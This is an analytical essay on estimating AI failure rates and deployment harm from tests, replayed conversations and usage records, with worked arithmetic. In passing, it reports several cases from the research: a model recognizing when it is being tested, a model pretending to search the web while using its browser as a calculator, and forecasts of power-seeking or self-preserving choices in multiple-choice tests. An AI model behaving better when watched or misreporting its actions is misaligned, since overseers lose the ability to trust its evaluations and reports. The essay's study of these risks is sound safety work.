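Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk in simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. For aggregate risk, they simulated deployments of up to 500,000 queries by reusing some. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, all of which Anthropic replaced long ago.

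They compared the method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives average absolute errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

| Forecast for the misuse queries | Extreme-value method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Error in worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of worst-query forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
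| Error in behaviour frequency | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Error in aggregate risk, from 1,000 tests | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The extreme-value method was clearly better, and its errors tended to be on the cautious side, but its error of 1.7 powers of ten is still a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the worst-query forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three powers of ten on average. The typical forecast was therefore useful, but some were far off, and a developer could not have known in advance which kind it had.

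Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular sentence, because that takes little compute. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers per query and looked for a telling keyword anywhere in each answer. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

They also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions under different standing instructions. Their forecasts of the worst-case probability had an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. In the cases that matter most, where no tested instruction had pushed the probability above one half, the advantage was smaller, with an average error of 0.14 compared with 0.18.

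All of this assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues varied only the number of queries, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to a model and that people may use it in new settings. Their simulated deployments were also at most a thousand times larger than the test sets. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation. That seems optimistic, since a billion queries is a million times more than 1,000 tests, and nobody has checked the extrapolation that far out.

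### Follow-up work in 2026

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the most direct reason to doubt the extrapolation. The paper applies it to prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, to forecast replies that begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven open models tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

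They trace the error to several sources. A line fitted to only ten scores is noisy, which usually makes the forecast too high. The true tail may also curve away from the line in either direction. The most dangerous error arises when deployment includes a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. To study it, they built a game in which a model must keep a password secret and 0.32% of prompts are optimized attacks. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained no such attack, so the line described only ordinary prompts, while a deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one attack.

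Both sets in the password game came from the same distribution, so a developer can satisfy the main assumption of Jones and colleagues and still get a forecast that is much too low. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself until the forecast fits. This cut the squared error about 60-fold in the password game, and a gentler version cut it 3.2-fold on the toxic prompts. They trained only fairly small models and warn that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of safety.

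Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate elicitation probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition. They alter a model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the altered one. An answer that is 100 times likelier in the altered model counts as one hundredth of an answer. They used the resulting estimates to forecast average and worst-case harm on unseen queries accurately. The method requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models usually lack.

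It is hard to say which result is more typical, because the two teams studied different behaviours and prompts. For now, an extreme-value forecast is better evidence than a count of zero failures, but it is not an upper bound. A developer can at least check the forecast on a small scale, for example by using a random 100 of 10,000 test queries to predict the worst of the full set.

### Models that recognize tests

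Every estimate so far assumes that the model behaves the same in tests as in use. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual, in which case the tests would underestimate the failure rate in use. Running more tests would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how easily OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could tell tests from real use. When asked to classify records of its own earlier work, the model labelled 98.9% to 100% of conventional test runs as tests, depending on the test, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Its unprompted remarks are stronger evidence that it notices tests without being asked. In its written reasoning, the model mentioned that someone might be testing its alignment in 1.2% of runs in one group of alignment tests and 26.8% in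 another, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. These figures do not measure how much recognizing a test changes the failure rate.

As a remedy, Williams and colleagues propose testing on real conversations. They take past ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, delete the old model's last reply and have the new model write another. A language model grader then counts the failures. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of these replayed conversations as tests, about the same share as for real ones.

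Replay also makes the sample far more representative, and OpenAI can compare each forecast with what happens after release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 across several GPT-5 releases and about 1.3 million conversations. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while pretending to search the web. OpenAI had forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2. It attributes most of the error to differences between the replay software and the real product.

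Replay did not clearly beat the simplest alternative, which is to assume that the new model will fail as often as the old one. It gave the better forecast in 11 of 20 categories of failure. It did so in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and those are the changes a developer most needs to foresee.

The method is also weak for rare failures. OpenAI puts the method's limit at about one in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of 1 million has about a 10% chance of containing one. Developers therefore still need artificial tests for the gravest harms, and a model's ability to recognize tests weakens the evidence most for those harms.

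### Sampling from usage records

After release, a developer can measure failures in real use directly, most obviously by having people read a random sample of conversations. But if 500 conversations in a million contain a failure, a random sample of 1,000 will usually contain one or none.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform Pinterest estimates how common such content is. Each day its system samples images, favouring those that many people saw and those that a risk model scores highly. It then weights each sampled image to correct for its chance of selection. The risk scores affect only which images the system checks, so inaccurate scores make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

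The same approach works for conversations. In an invented example, a risk score places 10,000 of a million conversations in a high-risk group and the rest in a low-risk group. Reviewers read 500 from each and find 25 failures in the high-risk sample and none in the low-risk sample. This implies about 500 failures in the whole high-risk group. The best estimate for the low-risk group is zero, but the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 500, or 5,940 failures among its 990,000 conversations. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the low-risk group, so the reviewers should read more of those conversations.

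A sample represents only the records it could have included. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and all traffic from other companies' software. They did so for privacy and engineering reasons, but the resulting rates provide little information about a hospital that reaches the model through its own software.

### Correcting for classifier errors

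Developers usually have an automatic classifier, often another language model, label the conversations. Even a very accurate classifier can give a badly wrong rate when failures are rare, because there are so many harmless conversations it could mislabel.

Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations contain a failure, and a classifier catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless conversations. It flags 900 real failures and 999 harmless conversations, 1,899 in all. A developer who used the flagged share as the failure rate would report 0.19%, nearly twice the true rate of 0.1%.

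The standard correction is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from 1978. Write θ for the true rate, r for the share of failures that the classifier catches, and f for the share of harmless conversations that it wrongly flags. The flagged share is then

flagged share = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

and solving for the true rate gives

θ = (flagged share − f) / (r − f)

In the example, this is (0.001899 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001) = 0.001, the correct rate.

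The correction worked because the example gave the exact value of f. A real developer has to estimate f, perhaps by running the classifier on 10,000 conversations that people have confirmed to be harmless. If it wrongly flags 10 of them, the estimate is 0.1%, but with so few flagged cases the true value could plausibly be between 0.05% and 0.18%. The formula gives about 1,600 failures per million conversations for the lower value and about 100 for the higher one, so the correction removes the bias but leaves an uncertainty of a factor of 16.

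When failures are this rare, it is better to have people check the flagged conversations. In the example, they would read 1,899 conversations and find 900 real failures. Dividing 900 by the 90% catch rate gives an estimated total of 1,000 failures. Checking by hand removes the false positives without estimating f, and the remaining uncertainty is about the failures the classifier missed. If 1,899 conversations are too many to read, people can check a random sample of them.

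*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the formula also becomes unstable when the classifier barely separates failures from harmless cases, because r − f is then close to zero. The formula breaks down completely for a check that flags nothing, as Zhang and colleagues note of theirs, and no other formula could recover a failure rate from such a check.

Comparing a forecast with later records does not remove this problem if the same grader produced both numbers. Williams and colleagues found good agreement, which shows that they could predict what their graders would report. If a grader misses half the failures of some kind both before and after release, the two rates will match, but both will be half the true rate.

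### Harm outside the records and changes in use

A usage record shows what the system did but rarely what happened next. If someone takes a wrong dose on the medical assistant's advice, the developer will probably never hear about it. Complaints are a poor substitute for outcome data. Dobi and colleagues point out that people under-report many harms and that some users don't report forbidden content because they were looking for it. At Pinterest, measured prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. Complaints may therefore rise because failures have increased or only because the complaint button has become easier to see.

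For this reason it helps to define the failure as something visible in the record, such as a dangerous answer, and to estimate the resulting harm separately. The developer might follow up with a sample of consenting users, or compare its records with hospital data. Without such a study, the harm per failure is largely a guess, even if the developer knows the failure rate well.

The rate can also change while the model stays the same. Among the medical assistant's invented users, healthy adults had 0.5 failures per million conversations and seriously ill people had 5.5. When ill people accounted for a tenth of the conversations, the overall rate was 1 per million. If the assistant becomes popular in hospitals and ill people's share rises to a fifth, the overall rate becomes 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 5.5 = 1.5 per million. A developer that tracks only the overall rate might look for a fault in the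 model. With separate rates for each group, the developer could find the real cause and forecast the effect of such a change before it happens.

The practical effect of such shifts is uncertain. Williams and colleagues estimate that even if their replay software had matched the real product perfectly, changes in what people asked would have caused errors of up to about 2.5-fold for GPT-5.4. That is fairly reassuring when one chatbot replaces a similar one. They caution that it is not evidence about a product that gains major new abilities, because its users and their requests may both be quite different.

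### How more use improves the estimate

Wider use also provides more evidence about the failure rate. Suppose the medical assistant's developer can detect every dangerous answer and finds 10 in the first 10 million conversations. The estimated rate is 1 per million, with a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 1.8. After 500 million conversations, the developer has found 500. The estimate is still 1 per million, but the interval has narrowed to between 0.91 and 1.09. The number of people who have received dangerous advice has also grown fiftyfold.

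The gain depends on checking more conversations as use grows. If reviewers read 1,000 conversations a month regardless of traffic, they gather the same amount of evidence each month while the number of failures rises. Old records also become less useful each time the model or its users change, so a developer that replaces its model every few months may never build up much evidence about any one version.

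If a failure has not occurred in n uses, the rule of three says its rate could be as high as 3/n, so the next n uses could bring up to 3 expected failures, whether n is a thousand or a billion. A longer clean record, which developers sometimes offer as evidence of safety, therefore lowers the bound on the rate but not the bound on expected failures over an equal number of further uses. Three wrong restaurant recommendations would not matter, but for a failure that could kill thousands of people, the developer would need evidence other than the clean record.

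## Calculating total risk as use grows

With a failure rate and a count of uses, a developer can calculate expected harm by multiplication. If people use a system N times in a year, each use fails with probability p, and each failure does an average amount of harm s, then

Expected harm = N × p × s

This holds whether or not the failures are related. For groups as different as the medical assistant's healthy and seriously ill users, the developer should calculate each group's total separately and add the totals.

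For the gravest harms, the developer needs the probability of at least one event instead. If uses are independent, all N pass without a failure with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, which gives

Probability of at least one event = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

For a failure rate of one in a billion, the results are:

| Uses | Expected events | Probability of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.001 | about 0.1% |
| 1 billion | 1 | about 63% |
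| 10 billion | 10 | over 99.99% |

At a million uses, the expected number of events and the probability of at least one are almost equal. At a billion, the expected number is 1 but the probability is only 63%, because some periods would have two or more events and 37% would have none. At 10 billion, the expected number is 10 and the probability is already near 100%. Another tenfold increase in use would raise the expected number to 100 but barely change the probability. The probability is therefore most informative while the expected number is below about 3.

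To hold the probability of at least one failure to 1% over 10 billion uses, a developer would need a failure rate of about one in a trillion, which is far lower than any feasible number of tests could establish.

### The break-even rule

Write h for the expected harm per use, p × s. The old total is N × h. If use grows by a factor g and the harm per use changes to h′, the new total is g × N × h′. It is lower than the old total only if

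h′ / h < 1 / g

For total harm to fall, harm per use must fall by more than 50% if use doubles and by more than 90% if use grows tenfold. The medical assistant's use grew fivefold, so assuming the same harm per failure, its failure rate needed to drop from 2 to below 0.4 per million. The developer reduced it only to 1 per million. When uses are independent, the same rule applies to the probability of at least one event, because for small p that probability depends almost entirely on N × p.

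Fast growth in use can make it hard to keep total harm constant. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026), an OpenAI product lead said that ChatGPT had reached 1.2 billion active users after adding 200 million in two months. The number of users therefore grew by a factor of 1.2, and harm per user would have had to fall by 17% in those two months to keep total harm from rising.

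### People in distress on ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) provides some of the numbers that the rule requires, estimating how many weekly users show signs of serious distress. The company's chief executive had recently put weekly users at 800 million, as noted by Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme. The last column below uses the current figure of 1.2 billion and assumes that the share of users showing each sign has not changed.

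| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People a week at 800 million users | People a week at 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

Some people appear in more than one row, so adding the rows would count them more than once. OpenAI describes the figures as initial estimates and warns that small differences in measurement can change them a lot. They are also getting old. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gave a new count of more than 900 million weekly users but no new rates.

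The table counts people in distress, which is a different thing from people whom ChatGPT has harmed. Psychosis and suicidal thoughts are present in every large population, so even a perfectly safe chatbot with 800 million users would have many such conversations. An estimate of harm has to include how the model responds:

People who get a bad response = N × d × b

Here N is the number of users, d is the share in distress, and b is the probability that a person in distress gets a bad response. OpenAI has published d and the change in the rate of bad responses, but not the rate itself. If b were, hypothetically, 2%, then 11,200 of the 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania would get a bad response each week, and if it were 10%, 56,000 would. OpenAI also defines a bad response broadly, as anything that does not fully comply with its guidelines, so some bad responses may do no harm.

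The published reductions are still enough to apply the break-even rule. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update cut bad responses in real traffic by 65% for both psychosis and mania and suicide and self-harm, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. A 65% cut leaves 35% of the old rate, so 2.9-fold growth in use would cancel it. Fivefold growth would cancel an 80% cut.

The comparison was with a model released in August 2025, when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users. Growth to 1.2 billion is a 1.7-fold increase, so if nothing else changed, the weekly number of bad responses for psychosis, mania and suicide would now be about 40% below its August 2025 level.

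But people also use ChatGPT more often over time, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). If each person in distress now has twice as many of these exchanges, the growth factor becomes 3.4. The number of bad responses is then about 20% higher than in August 2025 for psychosis, mania and suicide, though still about 30% lower for emotional reliance. The doubling is hypothetical, and OpenAI has replaced its default model several times since, so neither result is a finding about ChatGPT today. But they show that OpenAI's large improvement could disappear with a plausible rise in the number of exchanges per person in distress, which the company does not publish.

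### Why a hard test score cannot be multiplied by all users

OpenAI has not published the rate of bad responses in traffic, and the failure rate on its safety tests can't be used in its place. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the October model passed 92.6% of a set of mental-health conversations, so it failed 7.4%. Multiplying 7.4% by 800 million users gives 59 million bad responses, a meaningless figure because most users were not discussing their mental health. Multiplying it by the 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania gives 41,000, which is also wrong because OpenAI built the test from cases that its existing models handled badly.

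OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) shows the size of the error because it reports both kinds of measurement for harassment. The model failed 17.8% of the hard test conversations. OpenAI also replayed broadly representative real conversations and estimated that about 0.056% of the model's turns would break the harassment policy. Over a billion turns, the representative rate gives 560,000 violations, while the test score gives 178 million, about 320 times as many. Even the lower figure probably overstates the residual risk, since it leaves out OpenAI's safeguards around the model. OpenAI describes the replay method as experimental and sometimes significantly biased.

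OpenAI's figures for October 2025 suggest that a hard test doesn't reliably give the right percentage improvement. If it did, it could still be useful, because the break-even rule needs only a ratio. Failures on the mental-health test fell by 90%, from 72.7% to 7.4%, which overstated the 65% reduction in failures in traffic. Failures on the test for suicidal intent fell by 47%, from 12.6% to 6.7%, which understated the reduction in traffic, again 65%.

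Sometimes even the direction of a change in risk is uncertain. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) compares an August model with the one it replaced. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of messages that broke policy rose from 3.3% to 9.9% with the new model, but OpenAI observed no increase in undesirable responses when it tried that model on real users.

How reassuring that is depends on the size of the trial. For an earlier release, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) warned that bad responses were so rare, and the trials so small, that the measurements had wide error bars. In a hypothetical trial with a million users, 0.15%, or 1,500 people, would show signs of suicidal planning. If 1% of them got a bad response, the developer would expect 15 cases, and an increase to 20 could easily be due to chance.

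A total built from these categories would also leave out milder problems. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) acknowledges that most evaluations in this area have focused on emergencies. Poor advice about an ordinary quarrel does much less harm each time than poor advice in an emergency, but many more people ask about quarrels.

### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, comes closer to measuring harm because it looks for signs of what users did next. The researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions go against their values. For example, a chatbot might confirm a user's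 belief that the government is stalking them, or write a break-up message that the user sends unchanged and regrets.

To protect privacy, the researchers had language models classify the conversations. A small model first removed irrelevant ones, such as those about purely technical work. A larger model then rated the rest, from none to severe, for their potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Where the potential was moderate or severe, it also looked for evidence that the distortion had happened, such as the user expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

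Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common severe category, at 0.076% of conversations. The model detected evidence of actual distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, of actual distorted actions in 0.018%, and of actual distorted value judgements in none. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, Sharma and colleagues calculate that about 76,000 would have severe potential for distorted beliefs. The same multiplication gives 48,000 with signs of actual distorted beliefs and 18,000 with signs of actual distorted actions.

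The scaling assumes that the imaginary chatbot's users talk about the same things as Claude's. About 40% of the conversations in the study concerned software development, where fewer than 1% had moderate or severe potential for any distortion. The figure was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Ten million extra conversations about relationships would add about 800,000 with that potential, while ten million about software would add fewer than 100,000. A chatbot that people use mainly for company could have a much higher overall rate than Claude.

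None of these rates measures harm. As Sharma and colleagues point out, a doctor also has the potential to distort a patient's beliefs and choices, but usually doesn't. The cases of actual distortion are more worrying, because some users ended relationships or confronted people they believed were conspiring against them, and some lost money. But the study doesn't estimate the average loss, so it gives N × p without s. It also has no comparison group, and someone who already believed in a conspiracy might have acted on it without Claude.

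The rates for actual distortion could be wrong in either direction. Sharma and colleagues think they are probably too low, because people who regret following advice often don't come back to say so. Their screening step also missed a little over a tenth of the relevant conversations. But the classifier could still have rated many moderate conversations as severe, since the main check on it showed only that over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

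### When failures share a cause

The formula for the probability of at least one event assumes that failures are independent. This is doubtful for AI because millions of conversations run on the same model, and if the model has a flaw, all of them are exposed to it.

Suppose that a flaw exists with probability π, and that if it does, each use triggers it with probability q. If the flaw is absent, nothing happens however much people use the system. If it is present, the chance of at least one event is 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. Overall,

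Probability of at least one event = π × (1 − (1 − q)ᴺ)

As N grows, the term in brackets approaches 1 and the probability levels off at π. With the invented values π = 1% and q = one in a million, the average failure rate is π × q, or one in 100 million. The table compares this shared flaw with independent failures at the same average rate.

| Uses | Expected events in both cases | Probability of any event, shared flaw | Probability of any event, independent failures |
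|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.01 | 0.6% | 1% |
| 10 million | 0.1 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 million | 1 | 1% | 63% |
| 1 billion | 10 | 1% | over 99.99% |

At a billion uses, both cases have 10 expected events, but the likely outcomes are very different. With independent failures, at least one event is almost certain, and the developer will usually see between 4 and 16. With a shared flaw, there is a 99% chance of no events and a 1% chance of about 1,000, so a total of 10 is extremely unlikely. For a shared flaw, the developer should report both π and the number of events expected if the flaw exists, because reporting only the 1% leaves out how many events could occur.

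Safeguards also affect the two totals differently. If a filter makes the flaw ten times less likely to be triggered, the expected number of events at a billion uses falls from 10 to 1, but the probability of at least one stays at 1%, because 100 events would still follow if the flaw existed. To lower that probability, the developer has to make the flaw itself less likely, for example by searching more thoroughly before release. Each new model also adds a chance of a flaw. If ten releases each have an independent 1% chance of a flaw, the chance that at least one is flawed is 9.6%, even if total use stays the same.

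One advantage of a shared flaw is that a single repair removes it everywhere. At 10 million uses a day, the flaw in the example would cause 10 events a day. A developer that noticed the first event and took five days to repair the flaw would see about 50 events instead of 1,000. With ten times the use, it would see about 500 in the same five days, so a more widely used system needs a faster response to keep the damage the same.

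Early use also provides evidence about whether the flaw exists. If it did, 10 million uses would produce 10 events on average, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 22,000. Seeing none would therefore almost rule out this flaw, but not one with a much lower q or one that needs a trigger nobody has yet supplied, such as a certain date or an attack that hasn't been invented.

### Theft and a limited number of attackers

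Some of the gravest harms have little to do with the number of conversations. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that anyone with suitable computers needs to run it, is a single event. Its probability depends on the developer's security, the number of places that hold a copy and the determination of the thieves. If, for illustration, the risk were 0.1% a year at each data centre, the total annual risk would be about 0.5% for a developer with 5 data centres and 2% for one with 20. Wider use raises this risk only indirectly, if the developer copies the weights to more places to serve more customers. The harm after a theft depends on how the thieves use the model, which the developer's records don't show.

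Misuse for weapons may level off for a different reason, which is that few people both want to build a weapon and have the skill to use a model's help. Suppose 20 capable groups try, and each has a 5% chance of getting what it needs. The expected number of successes is 1, and if the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one is 64%. If the number of users then grows from 100 million to a billion, most of the new users are students and office workers, and the number of capable groups rises to perhaps 22. The expected number of successes rises to 1.1 and the probability of at least one to 68%. A developer that assumed successes grow in proportion to users would have forecast 10.

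That argument assumes that most capable attackers were already using the model. It is weaker for a product that has just become free or opened in new countries. A more capable model could also raise the total, even if use didn't grow, by helping people who previously lacked the skill. If the number of capable groups rose from 20 to 200, the expected number of successes would rise tenfold. The attempts also may not be independent, because one published method of getting round the safeguards could help every group at once.

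### Many institutions using one model

A shared flaw is especially serious when the users are institutions that others depend on. Researchers call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farms that plant a single crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan modelled this formally in 2021. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their finding that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than independent, less precise judgements would.

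Monoculture also weakens backup systems. Suppose a bank has two AI agents check each payment, and each misses 1% of frauds. If their errors are independent, both agents miss 1 in 10,000 frauds. If they always make the same errors, both miss 1 in 100. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both miss about 1 in 200, which is much closer to the rate for one agent than for two independent ones. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents built on the same model can fail together on the same inputs, and says that using one base model for all agents is the status quo.

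Buying the second agent from another company might help less than the bank hopes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models tend to make the same errors, especially larger models and models from the same company. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated financial markets with AI agents as traders and found that two highly capable models from different companies were more alike than two weak models from the same company. The papers differ on how much the company matters, but both suggest that models become more alike as they improve. If so, better models could lower each institution's failure rate while making joint failures a larger share of the failures that remain.

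Adding more institutions does not average this risk away. If k institutions have equally variable losses, with variance σ² and correlation ρ between any two, the variance of their average loss is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

With no correlation, a thousand institutions reduce the variance to a thousandth of σ², but with a correlation of 0.1 it never falls below a tenth of σ², however many institutions join. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* similarly predicts that correlated risk among AI agents will persist as their number grows, but its experiments did not vary the number of agents. As a precedent, it cites the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms with similar rules briefly wiped nearly $1 trillion off share prices. The crash is good evidence that correlated algorithms can fail together, but little evidence of how often today's models would.

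There is also a dispute about whether monoculture is bad for the people the algorithms judge. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants. If their decisions were independent, the chance that all ten would reject a particular good applicant would be one in 10 million. If all ten used one algorithm, the chance would be one in five.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture raises the risk of this kind of exclusion, and warn against a quick analogy with agriculture. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper, so the doubts come from someone who knows the problem. The arithmetic above exaggerates the difference, because ten separate algorithms trained on similar data would not be independent. The case for worrying about monoculture is stronger for backup systems, because a backup is useful only if it works when the main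 system fails.

### Which harms outpace use

Totals for most ordinary errors, such as wrong facts and bad advice, should grow roughly in proportion to use if the users and their questions stay similar. Other totals do not grow proportionally.

| Growth compared with use | Total | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | Expected errors in ordinary answers | Each use adds about the same risk |
| In proportion | Expected events from a shared flaw | More uses can trigger it |
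| Slower | Probability of any event from a shared flaw | It cannot exceed the probability that the flaw exists |
| Slower | Model theft | It depends on security and the number of copies |
| Slower | Weapons misuse | New users include few capable attackers |
| Faster | Failures that get past a fixed number of reviewers | Review does not grow with use |
| Faster | Harm from joint failures of institutions that normally cover for one another | Each failure does more damage when no backup is working |

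Harm grows faster than use most clearly when a system relies on human review. Suppose a system produces 1,000 dangerous conversations a week and its reviewers can find and deal with 800, leaving 200. If use doubles and the number of reviewers doesn't, they miss 1,200 of 2,000 dangerous conversations, and the harm grows sixfold. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* provides some evidence that this happens, describing a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content among millions of ChatGPT messages.

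Harm can also grow faster than use when people start using a system differently. In feedback that Claude's users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025, Sharma and colleagues found a rising share of conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. They could not identify the cause, which may only be a change in who sent feedback. But if the same trend held across all conversations, the number with this potential would have grown faster than the total number of conversations.

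The break-even rule still holds in all these cases, provided the developer measures harm per use at the new scale. In the review example, harm per use tripled when use doubled, although the model was no worse. A developer that relied on the figure from before the growth would have forecast 400 dangerous conversations getting past its reviewers, a third of the real number. A developer can check its records for this problem by comparing months in which the same model had different amounts of use. If harm per use was higher in the busier months, a projection that assumes harm grows in proportion to use will probably be too low.

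## Accounting for integration and dependence

Suppose a company's AI agent prepares payments to suppliers. Most of its mistakes cost nothing if an accountant checks each payment carefully, but the same mistakes cost money if the agent pays suppliers directly. They cost more once the agent handles larger accounts, or once no one on staff remembers how to trace and recover a payment. The failure rate and the number of payments could be the same in all of these cases.

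The formula N × p × s combines all these differences in s, the average harm per failure. A developer can measure s for a past month, but to predict how it will change, they must separately estimate how many failures do any harm and how bad the harmful ones are.

### Failure, harm and severity

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, split the expected loss from one action or decision into three factors:

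Expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm given failure) × expected severity

P(failure) is the failure rate. P(harm given failure) is the probability that a failure gets past every check and does damage, and expected severity is the average loss when it does. The product of the last two is s.

Integration mainly raises the chance that a failure gets through and the severity of those that do. Fewer approvals let more failures through, and access to more critical systems makes each one more harmful. Dependence mainly raises severity, because people who have lost the relevant skills take longer to recover from a failure. It can also let more failures through if reviewers become worse at spotting errors.

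Earlier, a monitor that stops a dangerous answer counted as lowering the failure rate. Here a failure occurs when the agent proposes a wrong action, so a check that stops the action lowers the second factor instead. Either convention works, but a developer that counts the same check in both factors will underestimate the loss.

Srivastava and Sah show that if every wrong action the system carries out does harm, the second factor equals the share of wrong actions that it carries out. An operator can measure that share by planting errors and counting how many get through. This assumption overstates the risk when staff can reverse an action before it does damage.

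The formula assumes that harm occurs only after a failure and that the failure rate does not depend on how automated the system is. Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that the second assumption may be wrong, since a firm might test a highly automated system more thoroughly, or might give it more decisions and therefore stranger cases.

In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) edited records of agents at work and asked 20 models to choose the next step. When the edit removed the chance to review an action before it took effect, 52.3% of the cases that had been safe became unsafe. The models may not have behaved worse in all of these cases, because the same action can be safe with a confirmation step and unsafe without one. Even so, a developer that tests an agent with a confirmation step can't assume that the results hold once customers switch that step off.

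### Harm without a failure

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) builds the same three factors into a method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system. The method applies to a "configured system", meaning a model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data and safeguards. All three factors can change with the configuration, so the method doesn't require a constant failure rate.

R-BED is a specification that has not been empirically validated. Srivastava lists seven hypotheses for others to test, and the main worked example is a refund agent with invented results. The method can help a developer organise its evidence, but there is no evidence yet that it leads to better decisions.

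Its most useful addition is to keep two other routes to harm separate, because neither requires the system to fail:

- **Intended behaviour:** P(harmful behaviour) × expected severity. A refund agent can apply the company's policy exactly as written and still harm customers if the policy is unfair.
- **Misuse:** P(attempt) × P(success given attempt) × expected severity. The probability of an attempt isn't fixed, because attackers respond to what a system can do and how well its operator protects it.

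Integration can increase both the incentive to attack a system and the harm it can do before anyone notices. An agent that can send money is a more attractive target than one that only answers questions, and the first agent can also apply a bad policy to thousands of customers before anyone complains. A developer can add the expected losses from the three routes, as long as it doesn't count any loss twice.

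### A more reliable agent that causes larger losses

In an invented example, an agent performs a million actions a month. Its developer makes it four times as reliable, while its customers remove most approval steps and connect it to more valuable systems.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions a month | 1 million | 1 million | None |
| Failure rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 40,000 | A quarter |
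| Failures a month | 100 | 25 | A quarter |
| Share that escape review | 10% | 60% | 6 times |
| Harmful failures a month | 10 | 15 | 1.5 times |
| Loss per harmful failure | $100 | $500 | 5 times |
| Expected loss a month | $1,000 | $7,500 | 7.5 times |

A statement that gave only the failure rate and the number of actions would suggest that the risk had fallen by 75%.

If use then grows tenfold and nothing else changes, the expected loss rises to $75,000 a month, 75 times the original figure. If reviewers can still catch only 10 failures a month, as they did at a million actions, the loss rises to $120,000.

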